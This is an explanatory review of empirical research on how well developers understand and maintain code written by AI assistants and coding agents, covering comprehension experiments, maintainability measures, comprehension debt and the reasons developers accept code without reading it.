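# Human comprehension and maintainability of AI-written code: the empirical evidence

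## What do comprehension and maintainability mean, and how are they measured?

AI-written code is source code that a language model produced, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. Programmers have had popular tools for generating it since about 2021. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 Microsoft, Meta and Google had said publicly that AI wrote roughly a third of their new code. People still have to correct and extend this code and answer for it when it fails, so researchers have been testing whether people can understand, maintain and review it, and whether it is secure.

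The results depend a good deal on the tool, and the tools have changed fast. Borg and colleagues sort them into three generations. Completion tools came first. The best known, GitHub Copilot, dates from 2021 and suggests the next lines as the programmer types, drawing on little beyond the nearby code. Chat assistants followed with ChatGPT in November 2022. The programmer describes what she wants in plain language and gets back a function or more, which she pastes in unless she is using an editor with chat built in, such as Cursor. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, were on the rise by 2025. An agent takes a whole task, plans it, edits files across the project, runs the tests and revises until it reaches a stopping condition. Findings about completion tools therefore usually concern a few lines that a programmer saw before accepting them, whereas a programmer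 using an agent may never have looked at most of the code.

### From prompt to repair

Suppose a developer at a concert-ticket company has to let customers return part of a group booking. She prompts an agent, which edits five files, adds tests and reports that they pass. She skims the result and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. A program analyzes the code without running it and prints static-analysis warnings, which point to possible defects or poor construction. In code review, a colleague who did not make the change then inspects it before the merge. He asks about one name in the code and approves the change.

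Nine days later, the accounts department notices that refunds on discounted groups are a few cents too high. This is a silent error, a mistake that lets a program run but produces a plausible, wrong result. A third developer investigates and finds that the agent wrote a new rounding rule instead of calling the one the project already had. Programmers call this duplication. He rewrites a dozen lines, which now count towards churn, the share of newly added code that somebody changes or deletes soon afterwards, often within two weeks. The other lines stay unchanged, and the length of time a merged line goes unmodified is called code survival.

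Tidy code helps a developer repair refund logic faster, and so does a colleague who knows why the logic was written that way. Researchers measure the tidiness of code and people's understanding of it separately.

### Comprehension

Nobody can observe comprehension directly. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, points out that researchers worked for decades without defining it, so comprehension was in effect whatever their experimental tasks measured. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, adopt his definition of comprehension as the "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code", relative to the developer's task. For example, a developer fixing the rounding rule for refunds has to know how amounts flow through the refund code, but doesn't need to understand the seating plan.

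A developer reading code builds a mental model, an internal picture of the program. Wyrich reviews theories from the 1980s about what this model must contain. Letovsky included the program's goals, the actions and data structures that carry them out, and an explanation of how the two connect. Littman and colleagues called a model weak if it covered only what the parts of the program do, and strong if it also covered how the parts interact while the program runs. In their study, some developers systematically traced the flow of data through the whole program, while others read only what seemed relevant to the task. The systematic readers did better at modifying the program. A developer who lets an agent decide which files matter presumably has less occasion to read systematically, although the study predates coding agents and could not test this.

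*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich et al., 2022) is the best guide to how comprehension is measured in practice. It covers 95 experiments from 1979 to 2019 and counts the kinds of tasks participants had to do. Some experiments used several tasks.

| Task | Experiments (of 95) | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | 33 | Whether the person could change the code; the score also depends on what the examiner thought to ask |
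| Predict the program's output | 26 | Purpose: a person can trace a loop correctly and have no idea what it is for |
| Recall the code | 7 | Understanding that outlasts memory of the wording |
| Find a bug | 7 | The reasons behind the design, and anything the code ought to do and does not |
| Extend the code | 3 | The difference between understanding this program and being a good programmer |
| Give an opinion, for instance on how clear the code is | 27 | Misplaced confidence |

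Hardly any experiments asked participants to extend the code, although that task is the closest to a developer's daily work. The code was also mostly short. One group used snippets of 3 to 24 lines, another aimed for 30 to 70, and only three experiments used closed-source code from industry. The catalogue lists one experiment that required participants to bring their own code, and Oertel and colleagues, who reviewed the same 95, found none that measured how well people understood code they had written themselves. This gap was tolerable when everyone assumed that authors understand their code.

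Few researchers have compared these measures with one another, and Wyrich reports that those who did mostly found no correlation between the common ones. Two experiments on the same tool can therefore produce different results without either being wrong, if one tested participants with a quiz and the other asked them to find bugs. Oertel and colleagues chose planted errors because that task stays the same whether participants wrote the code, prompted a model for it or had never seen it before. A recall test would not work for participants who had never seen the code.

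### Why reading the code may not be enough

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that a program's text cannot carry all of this knowledge. He held that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, by which he meant the ability to work with the program and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it has the form it does. She can also see which existing facility a new feature resembles, and so where it belongs. Naur thought that nobody could reduce this sense of resemblance to rules, and therefore that no documentation could capture it.

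His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B was highly motivated and had the full annotated text, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, when the documentation discussed at length built-in facilities that would have done the job. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

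Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He considered it strictly impossible to revive a program from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

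Two cases are weak evidence for "strictly impossible". Naur knew both the compiler case and the other, a system of some 200,000 lines for monitoring factories, from his own experience or from people involved. The compiler case does show that good documentation and willing readers can fail to preserve a design. Naur did not consider AI agents, but his argument implies that a team can now own a program whose theory none of its members ever held. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) makes the milder claim that a developer who writes code from scratch, even messy code, builds at least a partial mental model of it, whereas a developer who accepts the same code from an AI may not.

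### Maintainability

Maintainability is the ease with which people can correct, extend or adapt code, especially people who did not write it. The usual reference is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. Its 2011 edition, which Borg and colleagues use, asks how effectively and efficiently one can modify a product. The 2023 edition, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), specifies who does the modifying: "the intended maintainers". Both editions divide maintainability into five parts:

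- modularity: a change to one component leaves the others alone
- reusability: other systems can use the same piece
- analysability: a maintainer can work out what a change would affect, or where a fault lies
- modifiability: a maintainer can make the change without introducing defects
- testability: somebody can devise and run a test that settles whether the product meets a requirement

According to a note in the 2023 text, maintainability can mean either a capability of the product or the quality that maintainers experience when they work on it.

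Researchers who study maintainability from the maintainer's perspective measure how long a later change takes. Borg and colleagues had participants build software with or without AI, then timed new developers as they extended it without AI. arc42, a reference site for software architects, suggests that working teams measure how long representative changes take, how many files and other artifacts each change touches, and how often changes fail or have to be rolled back. Timing a real change comes closest to the definition of maintainability, but it is expensive, and the change has to be small enough for volunteers to finish.

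Measures of the code itself are easier to collect, because a program can compute them for thousands of projects. Complexity measures count features such as branches and nested conditions. Others count duplicated blocks or static-analysis warnings, and the version history shows how much code is changed (churn) and how long it lasts (survival). Some firms combine several signs into one score. CodeScene, which sells code analysis and employs Borg, rates files from 1 to 10 and takes off points for more than 25 kinds of "code smell", or constructions worth cleaning up. In the company's own research, poor scores are associated with higher maintenance costs and more defects.

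All of these proxies can mislead. Some duplication is deliberate, and a warning marks only a possible defect. High churn may come from bad code or from a team that fixes things promptly. A line can survive for years because it works or because developers are afraid to change it.

### Debt in the code and debt in people

Technical debt consists of shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. Comprehension debt is the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to work on it. Many papers use the term "cognitive debt" instead, but not always with the same meaning. According to Oertel and colleagues, Kosmyna's group introduced that term in a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT.

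A team can have one of the two debts without the other. The ticket company, for example, could clean up its refund code so that the functions are short, the names are clear, the tests pass and the checker prints no warnings. One line might still hold every group refund for three days, for a reason the developer gave only in a prompt, in a window closed long ago. No analysis of the code would detect that nobody on the team knows whether removing the delay would please customers or break an agreement with the payment provider.

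Storey would count the missing reason separately. In her model, technical debt is in code, cognitive debt is in people, and intent debt is in the specifications, decision records and tests that fail to state what the system is for. Each kind of debt can worsen the others. For example, a newcomer cannot form a correct picture of a system whose purpose nobody wrote down. A later paper, *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), describes cognitive debt as the state in which no one can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do. Her example is a student team that stopped making progress in week eight of a course. The students blamed messy code, but when she talked it through with them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

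One classroom is weak evidence for the model, which is better used as a way to sort problems than treated as a finding. The model also includes Storey's hypothesis that AI tools may reduce technical debt, through automated refactoring and test generation, while the other two debts grow faster. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026), a study of the programs that scientists write for their own work, offers a different hypothesis, that technical and cognitive debt could grow together in a spiral because more code brings more technical debt.

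The definitions also differ in scale. Storey describes debt that a team accumulates over time, while Oertel and colleagues define it for one person facing one specific task. An afternoon-long experiment can measure an individual's gap, but it cannot show how a team loses shared knowledge over a year.

### What each kind of study can establish

A randomised experiment randomly assigns people to work with or without a tool, so it can show that the tool caused a difference for those people on that task. It is harder to generalise the result to other people and tasks. Borg and colleagues review several trials that measured speed. In GitHub's own research, freelancers using Copilot finished a small web server 55.8% faster. In a trial with 96 Google developers, the speedup was 21%, and it was not statistically significant after the analysts adjusted for skill and familiarity with the task.

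A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group that adopted a tool with the change in a similar group that did not. It can estimate a causal effect in real projects if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Repository mining is the analysis of version histories and pull requests. It can establish what happened to code across many projects, but it cannot by itself establish why, and it often cannot identify which lines a model wrote.

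A survey can show what developers believe and what they say they do. Liang and colleagues surveyed 410 people in January 2023, and the Copilot users among them estimated the AI-written share of their code at a median of 30.5%. This figure is based on the users' own judgment rather than a count of lines.

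## How well do developers understand code that AI wrote for them?

Developers understand code that a model wrote for them less well than code they wrote themselves, but far better than code they have never seen. Oertel and colleagues showed this most directly by testing the same 35 people on all three kinds of code. Other researchers used different tools and tests, and their results range from a very large loss of understanding to no detectable loss. Nearly all of these experiments appeared in 2026, though several used models that were already old or small by then.

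### Planted errors in three kinds of code

The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers with at least basic knowledge of Java. Each had three small tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice with different rules for different customers. They solved one task by hand, solved another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the remaining one. The researchers then tested their solutions, and anyone whose code failed had to revise it. The participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no reason to memorise anything.

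The experimenter then planted four errors in each program a participant had produced and five in the unseen program, which the researchers had prepared in advance. The errors included, for example, changing a plus to a minus, shifting a number by one or reversing a condition. Participants searched for the errors without outside help.

| | Self-written | AI-written | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
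| Time per error found (estimated mean) | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Whole search (average) | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

The estimated means come from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, task order and the participant's experience. They imply that finding an error took 28% longer in AI-written code than in self-written code, and 2.7 times as long in unseen code. (One sentence in the paper reverses this second comparison and reports that self-written code took 268% longer.) In unseen code, participants were also more likely to mark a correct line as an error.

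AI-written code has a large and statistically solid advantage over unseen code. The advantage of self-written code over AI-written code is much less certain, because the data are compatible with a saving per error of between about 1% and 38%.

It's also unclear how much of the author's advantage comes from understanding the code. Participants said they found 59.3% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the AI-written code. Oertel and colleagues concede that they may have partly measured recall. The whole experiment took place in one sitting, so it didn't test how much of the advantage would remain after a month.

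### What the saved time is worth

Participants took 14 minutes 31 seconds on average to produce a solution with the chat assistant and 24 minutes 41 seconds to write one by hand. The assistant saved them about ten minutes, but searching its code for errors took them thirty seconds longer. At this rate, a developer would have to search the same method about twenty times before the extra search time equaled the time saved.

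This calculation leaves out the errors that participants missed, which were 20% of those in AI-written code and 11.5% of those in their own. With four errors per program, that's about one additional missed error for every three programs. The net saving was 9 minutes 40 seconds per program, so the assistant stops saving time overall if each missed error later takes more than about 28 minutes to deal with. Many real errors take longer than that. The rounding error in the ticket company's refunds went unnoticed for nine days.

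On the other hand, code that has passed its tests seldom contains four errors in one method. If one method in ten contained a single error, and developers missed it at the same rates as in the experiment, each missed error would have to take up about 19 hours to cancel the time saved. This rough estimate uses averages and assumes that people and models make equally many mistakes, but it favours the assistant for small tasks.

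The experiment can't support the same conclusion for larger tasks. Each task required a single method, which a person can reread in a minute or two. None tested whether participants knew how a dozen components interact, the kind of knowledge that Naur's group B lacked. Three participants said they noticed little or no difference at this size but expected one on larger tasks.

The model is another limitation. To protect participants' data, the researchers ran Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, on their own hardware, and they switched off its step-by-step reasoning to get faster answers. When they tried the grading task on it beforehand, its first answer was wrong all ten times. Participants who got that task therefore had to correct the code or get the model to correct it, and presumably learned something about the code by doing so. Developers have less reason to examine code when the model's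 first answer works. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model could also improve understanding, because it might write code closer to what the developer expects.

Even here, ten participants said they had checked the AI-written code only superficially. One explained that the tests had passed and added, "That's a problem for my future self."

### When an agent writes the files

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page with a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 25-square board. Half the students used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had to write the page themselves, with help from a chatbot that could not see their files and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

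Afterwards, the researchers used another model to write twelve questions about each student's code. The students had not expected a quiz and could not look at their files, although some questions included a piece of the code.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and page elements does your code contain? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
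| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

The average over the four types is about 67% for agent users and 84% for chatbot users. That gap is much wider than Oertel's 80% against 88.5%, though the tests are too different for a strict comparison.

The gap is widest on the snippet question, where agent users recognised their own code barely more often than the 50% expected from guessing. This is the least worrying gap, because developers don't need to recognise a function's exact wording to maintain it. The question about purpose matters more. Agent users misjudged what the code was for more than a third of the time, even though the students had it in front of them.

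The groups tied on the questions closest to maintenance, which were about what a change would do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that students who work with an agent may still learn how the web page behaves even if they don't learn the code. They also suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but this is less plausible because both groups got a quarter of them wrong.

Agent users also had more code to remember. Their main program file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, partly because they had completed more of the task. They still understood their code less well than chatbot users did after the researchers adjusted for how much each student had completed.

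The students then had to extend their own game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone used the restricted chatbot. Students who had built their game with the agent did about as well as those who had used the chatbot. A statistical model suggests that the agent users' more complete starting code raised their performance on the extension by about 18 percentage points, while their weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers assigned the tools at random but could not assign comprehension, so these estimates depend on the model being right. If it is right, a team can lose understanding of its code without this showing in the next feature it delivers.

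### What people remember and learn

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed data from 55 novices who wrote three short C programs with help from either GPT-4.5 or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users wrote better code, scoring 89% against the web search users' 69%, but did worse on a quiz about the tasks. They scored 41% immediately afterwards and 39% after 48 hours, while the web search users scored 53% and 52%.

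The two groups therefore forgot at about the same rate, and the ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with. When students had to give a line of code from their own submission after two days, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not produce any, compared with 1 of the 26 others. The ChatGPT users had also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24. This may explain some of their deficit, but the deficit would still matter to an employer, because the tool is meant to save time.

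In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied the slightly different question of what developers learn about an unfamiliar library while AI helps them use it. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. They completed two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once, and then took a quiz on debugging, code reading and concepts. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

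Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group therefore scored 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though news reports often wrongly describe the result as "17% lower". The actual difference may be slightly smaller than 17 points, because Anthropic's description of its own chart puts the group without AI at about 65%, and the blog Engineer's Codex reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the loss.

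The quiz tested participants' knowledge of Trio, not of the programs they had produced. It is relevant to comprehension because a developer who doesn't know how a library works will struggle to tell whether AI-written code uses it correctly. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which test the skill such a developer would need.

Studies of learning outside programming have had mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI during a study session did better on a later test without it, and kept part of the gain a week later. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded students who had broken the test's rules.

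### Two experiments that found little or no difference

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar sports web application of 3,818 lines and asked them to add features, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, students finished the first part of the task in half the time, and their solutions passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored about the same on questions about the application, with 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

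All the students worked without Copilot first, so the order may have distorted the comparison. They had already spent half an hour in the application before they got Copilot, which should have raised their second score. The score did not rise, which could mean that Copilot cancelled the benefit of familiarity or, equally, that the students were tired towards the end of a session of almost two hours. With 15 participants, the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

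Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning 21 students to two groups. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and the other could only search the web. The students first added user registration to an online shop with well over 200 files, which required changing at least five of them. They then added a login function without any help. After each task, they sketched the system's architecture and answered questions about the implementation. Oertel and colleagues summarise the result as no major difference in comprehension between the groups.

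A null result from 21 people is weak evidence of no effect, because an experiment with ten or eleven people in each group would detect a difference as large as Shen and Tamkin's only about a third of the time.

These two experiments may also disagree with the others because, even without AI, participants would have written less of the code they were asked about. Oertel and Balepur asked participants about code they would otherwise have written themselves. Qiao asked about the whole application, to which a complete solution added only 70 to 80 lines, or about 2%. Participants who wrote those lines by hand would learn something about them but little about the other 3,800, which they had to learn by reading, with or without Copilot. If this explanation is right, AI reduces developers' understanding most on new projects and less on small changes to old ones, at least until the old project consists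 largely of earlier AI changes. No one has tested this by varying the share of the code that participants write.

### Delegation, explanation and inspection

Averages hide large differences between people using the same tool. Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their students into three types. Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and made the changes themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers worked out the concept and the plan but relied on AI to carry it out. "AI-steered" developers finished quickly with AI but understood little and struggled when they no longer had it. The researchers derived these types from the same recordings, test results and questionnaires that they then used to compare them, so the comparison describes 21 people and does not independently test the types.

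The other experiments do link handing the whole task to AI with poor comprehension. Oertel and colleagues measured how much of each participant's final program came from the model's replies and how much of the task description the participant had copied into prompts. Participants who were high on either measure searched for errors more slowly, and those high on both were slower still. Among Balepur's agent users, those who pasted in the task's requirements scored 65% on the comprehension questions, while those who translated the requirements into technical instructions, such as naming the page element to change, scored 74%. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment too, developers who handed over the coding learned least.

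The evidence conflicts on whether asking AI for explanations helps developers understand the code. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that developers in Shen and Tamkin's AI group who asked for explanations still learned the library. But in Balepur's experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64% on comprehension, the lowest of any prompting style. Perhaps they asked because they were already lost. Requests for explanations can also reflect different levels of understanding. A developer who asks why one function must wait for another already understands part of the problem, unlike someone who asks for an explanation of the whole project. Some of Qiao's students who wanted explanations from Copilot complained that it gave them little beyond the code.

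Qiao and colleagues found the most specific habit, which was going back to the program to check how it had changed. They split their students at the median comprehension score and compared screen recordings of the Copilot sessions. High scorers went from writing code to looking over the code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for low scorers. High scorers also spent twice as large a share of their time writing. Low scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's replies, compared with 8% for high scorers, so time spent reading AI output does not by itself indicate understanding.

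Inspecting the code seems to have helped Balepur's agent users as well. Those who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored 78%, while those who accepted them by typing the next prompt scored 62%. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average, perhaps because reviewing an agent's code may not teach developers as much as writing it.

All these links between habits and comprehension are correlations, because the researchers decided who got AI but let people use it as they liked. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies this weakness across the research on AI and learning. Programmers who were already skilled may both inspect code more and understand it better. The careful reviewers in Balepur's study had scored higher on a web programming test before the experiment. The pattern persisted when the researchers adjusted for that test,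 but they had only 27 agent users and call the analysis exploratory.

Better evidence about delegation comes from experiments that changed what the AI would do. Yao describes one by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high-school mathematics. Students with a standard ChatGPT interface did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Students with a version that gave hints also did better in practice, and they did not do worse on the exam. Balepur's main comparison has the same form, although the researchers don't present it that way. They randomly assigned students a tool that would write the program or one that refused to. Students with the refusing tool got less of the game working but understood their code better. This is causal evidence that delegation harms comprehension, at least among students.

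Mistakes may be part of the reason. According to The Decoder, the developers without AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment ran into more errors specific to the Trio library, which apparently helped them understand how it worked. Five of Oertel's participants said, without being asked, that they knew where to look for planted errors because they had already made those errors themselves. Developers miss these lessons when a tool gets the code right the first time.

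### Do people know how well they understand?

People's ratings of their own understanding partly predict their performance. Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of each solution from 1 to 5 before searching for errors, and each additional point was associated with about 20% less time per error. Balepur's students rated their understanding before the quiz, and their ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores. Two-thirds of Qiao's students said that Copilot had not helped them understand the application, which matches their test results.

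The ratings are less useful as a warning. Of Oertel's 33 participants, 18 gave their self-written and AI-written code the same rating, and 12 rated the AI-written code lower. The median for both was the maximum of 5. In interviews afterwards, all 33 agreed that they generally understand AI-written code less well than their own, but most had not noticed this with the program they had just submitted.

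Developers who notice that they understand their code less well don't necessarily want to switch tools. In Balepur's study, agent users reported a weaker understanding of their code than chatbot users did, but they still wanted to use the agent for their next task.

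## Why do developers accept code they do not understand?

Students accept AI-written code they don't understand because it saves them time, and some run into trouble when they have to change it. Ahmad (2026) found this in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, which analysed 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students worked in teams of four to six and spent eight weeks building an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. They could use any AI tool, and most often reported using ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and GitHub Copilot. The diaries did not count towards their grades, so they had less reason to hide careless habits.

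Ahmad describes four patterns that build up comprehension debt:

| Pattern | What students did | What it cost them later |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box acceptance | Pasted a whole layout file into ChatGPT, described the arrangement they wanted and used the file that came back | One student who wanted to change code that had worked at first struggled with even the simplest syntax |
| Context mismatch | Showed a chatbot one function or error message without the rest of the project | Rework: one student had to debug database queries because ChatGPT did not know how the database was built |
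| Dependency | Kept asking AI instead of reading documentation or working through errors | Shallow understanding, which in Ahmad's view left them unprepared for harder tasks |
| Verification bypass | Committed code that seemed to work without checking it | Errors that appeared only when the program ran |

Black-box acceptance is the only behavior for which Ahmad quotes a student who got stuck on a later change. The evidence for verification bypass is thin. Most of the students Ahmad quotes on it warn that AI output needs double-checking. Ahmad presents one student as an example of a late error, but that student had noticed that ChatGPT's solution was no use and solved the problem with teammates.

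Other students asked AI to explain code, or rewrote its output and made sure they understood it before using it. Ahmad concludes that the tools amplify a student's existing attitude. The diaries are consistent with that view, but they can't show whether the differences come from attitude or ability.

### How common is it?

Ahmad did not count how often each pattern occurred. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, deliberately gave no frequencies either. They reviewed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, mostly articles by practitioners. Their search terms included "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so they mainly found people who already saw a problem. Many of the pieces also respond to a single blog post by Storey, who co-wrote the review. The sources offer useful explanations of why developers accept code without examining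 it, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

Two small experiments provide counts of people who admitted to barely checking code. Ten of the 33 people whom Oertel and colleagues interviewed admitted to only superficial checks. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers used a coding agent to extend an open-source text-formatting program. All eight who worked with an experimental map of the project acknowledged accepting at least some changes without really checking them. In both experiments the code was for a study and nobody would depend on it, so the counts may not apply to paid work.

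The extreme case is vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in 2025 for programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He had throwaway weekend projects in mind, but the term is now often used more broadly. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) keeps the narrow meaning, which is asking an AI tool for code and not reading it. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found that the most common description was programming through prompts. Some developers even use the term when they still inspect and edit code by hand, so a developer who reports vibe coding may be reading all of the code.

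Researchers who watched people work found more checking than the term "vibe coding" suggests. In Sarkar and Drosos's *Vibe coding* (2025), an early field study, developers let AI write the code but quickly scanned the results and stepped in where they saw a problem, which required programming knowledge. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) avoided pure vibe coding altogether. That paper also cites a study in which 75% of participants said they read every line of AI-written code.

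That figure is hard to reconcile with Chou's eight out of eight. Developers may overstate how carefully they read code, and may be less careful in a laboratory than at work. The tools have also changed since 2025, and developers may read less as agents produce more code per request.

Accepting code without reading it is less risky for an expert like Karpathy, who can repair the code when the tool fails, than for a novice, who may only be able to prompt again. Six of Oertel's participants described repeatedly pasting in error messages and getting back new code that didn't work either.

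### Distrust and acceptance together

Developers generally distrust AI-written code, so blind faith in AI does not explain why they accept it unexamined. According to BetaNews' *Developers don't trust AI-generated code*, 96% of developers in a survey by Sonar, which sells code-analysis software, do not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct. Among less experienced developers, 66% say it often "looks correct but isn't reliable", and 40% say reviewing it takes more effort than reviewing human code.

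The article gives neither the number of respondents nor the exact questions, and the result benefits a firm that sells checking tools. Depending on the wording, the 96% could include everyone who expressed less than complete trust. In Chou's study, by contrast, participants' median rating of their trust in the agent was 17 out of 20 in one group and 18 in the other. Both results can be true, because a developer can find an assistant trustworthy without vouching for everything it produces.

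Developers can also distrust an agent and still not check its code. Suppose one in twenty of its changes contains a mistake that the tests miss. A developer who accepts every change unread will usually see nothing go wrong, and when a change does contain a mistake, the mistake may surface weeks later in someone else's work. She therefore gets almost no feedback that would teach her to check, even though she has good reason to distrust the agent.

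Developers also accept code more readily when less is at stake. Four of Chou's eight map users said they would not let the agent make such changes to a project of their own, and the other four would allow it only for less important work or after some checks. They were less strict in the study, possibly because its code didn't matter to them.

### Passing tests and tidy code

The most obvious substitute for understanding code is checking that it passes its tests. In Chou's study, all 48 attempts at a task passed every supplied test within the 15 minutes allowed, and participants who finished early spent the remaining time inspecting the code. They then scored a median of about 6 out of 16 points on questions about the features they had just built, even though they could still look at the project.

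Oertel and colleagues checked the screen recordings to see whether participants had spent some of the time the assistant saved them on extra testing. They found no obvious difference. Of the 35 participants, 25 ran the test suite on their own code and 27 ran it on the AI-written code.

These measurements, which come from programming itself, show that people can pass the tests while understanding little of the code. Neither experiment had a group that worked without tests, so the results can't establish that passing tests caused people to stop examining the code.

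The idea that neat code makes developers less cautious is based on their own accounts. One developer in Tavantzis's collection describes opening an AI-assisted pull request, noticing how polished it looks and instinctively feeling that it is fine. Sonar's respondents describe a similar problem with code that looks correct. But eight of Oertel's participants, mostly less experienced ones, said they understood code less well because it differed from what they expected, for example by using unfamiliar functions or being too complex. None of these studies tested the effect of neatness by giving reviewers the same faulty code in tidy and untidy versions.

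### Time pressure, automation bias and lost skill

Time pressure is another explanation that rests on testimony. Practitioners say that understanding code takes work and accepting it doesn't, so developers facing a deadline are more likely to accept it. Some add that organisations reward output, and that AI produces more code than anyone has time to review in depth. This is plausible, but researchers would have to vary the deadline to show that it changes how carefully people check code.

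Automation bias, a concept from other fields, means favouring an automated system's suggestion and ignoring contrary information from elsewhere, even when that information is right. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of the bias on research that includes studies of doctors using software to support clinical decisions. A comparable test in programming would give developers a wrong suggestion together with evidence against it, such as documentation that contradicts the code. Accepting code unread is a different failure, because the developer has seen no contrary evidence to ignore.

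van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, describe a related habit that they call "fly-by approval". A developer whose agent keeps asking for permission gets used to clicking yes, much as people do with cookie banners. This is the researchers' interpretation of a 90-minute discussion among 22 practitioners and academics at a conference in Germany in July 2026. They did not count or time any approvals.

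The problem may get worse over time as developers lose the skill to check AI-written code. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Oertel and colleagues cite, that automation erodes the skill people need to supervise it. One participant in van Heesch's discussion compared programmers with pilots, who must fly without the autopilot for a certain time to stay in practice. Some in the group kept certain tasks away from AI to preserve their skills, while others saw no reason to do work the tool could do.

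Researchers have found something similar in programming, but mainly among people who were still learning. Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 69 high-school students who were new to Python. Students who had relied on AI to solve tasks consistently did worse when they later coded without it. Oertel and colleagues cite a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri's group. Routine, trusting use of AI was associated with less reflection and critical thinking, though a survey can't show which came first. Neither study tested whether experts lose skills they once had, which Bainbridge's argument also covers.

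Ahmad points out that students often turn to AI because they lack knowledge, and for the same reason can't tell when it is wrong. Telling them to verify the output does little if they don't know what correct output looks like.

### When is delegation reasonable?

Developers don't need to understand every piece of code. One participant in van Heesch's discussion was willing to accept things without fully understanding them if the "blast radius", the damage an error could do, was limited. The group agreed that scrutiny should depend on how uncertain a decision is and how hard it would be to change later. Eleven of Oertel's participants felt more comfortable delegating tasks that were less critical, less complex or easy to verify.

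Tavantzis and colleagues note that developers have always used libraries and copied snippets they did not fully understand. They add that one person's ignorance need not be a problem as long as someone else on the team has the knowledge.

This defence works well for a throwaway script, or for a function that a few examples can test thoroughly. It is weaker for code that will stay in a product because, unlike a well-maintained library, an agent's code may have nobody who understands it.

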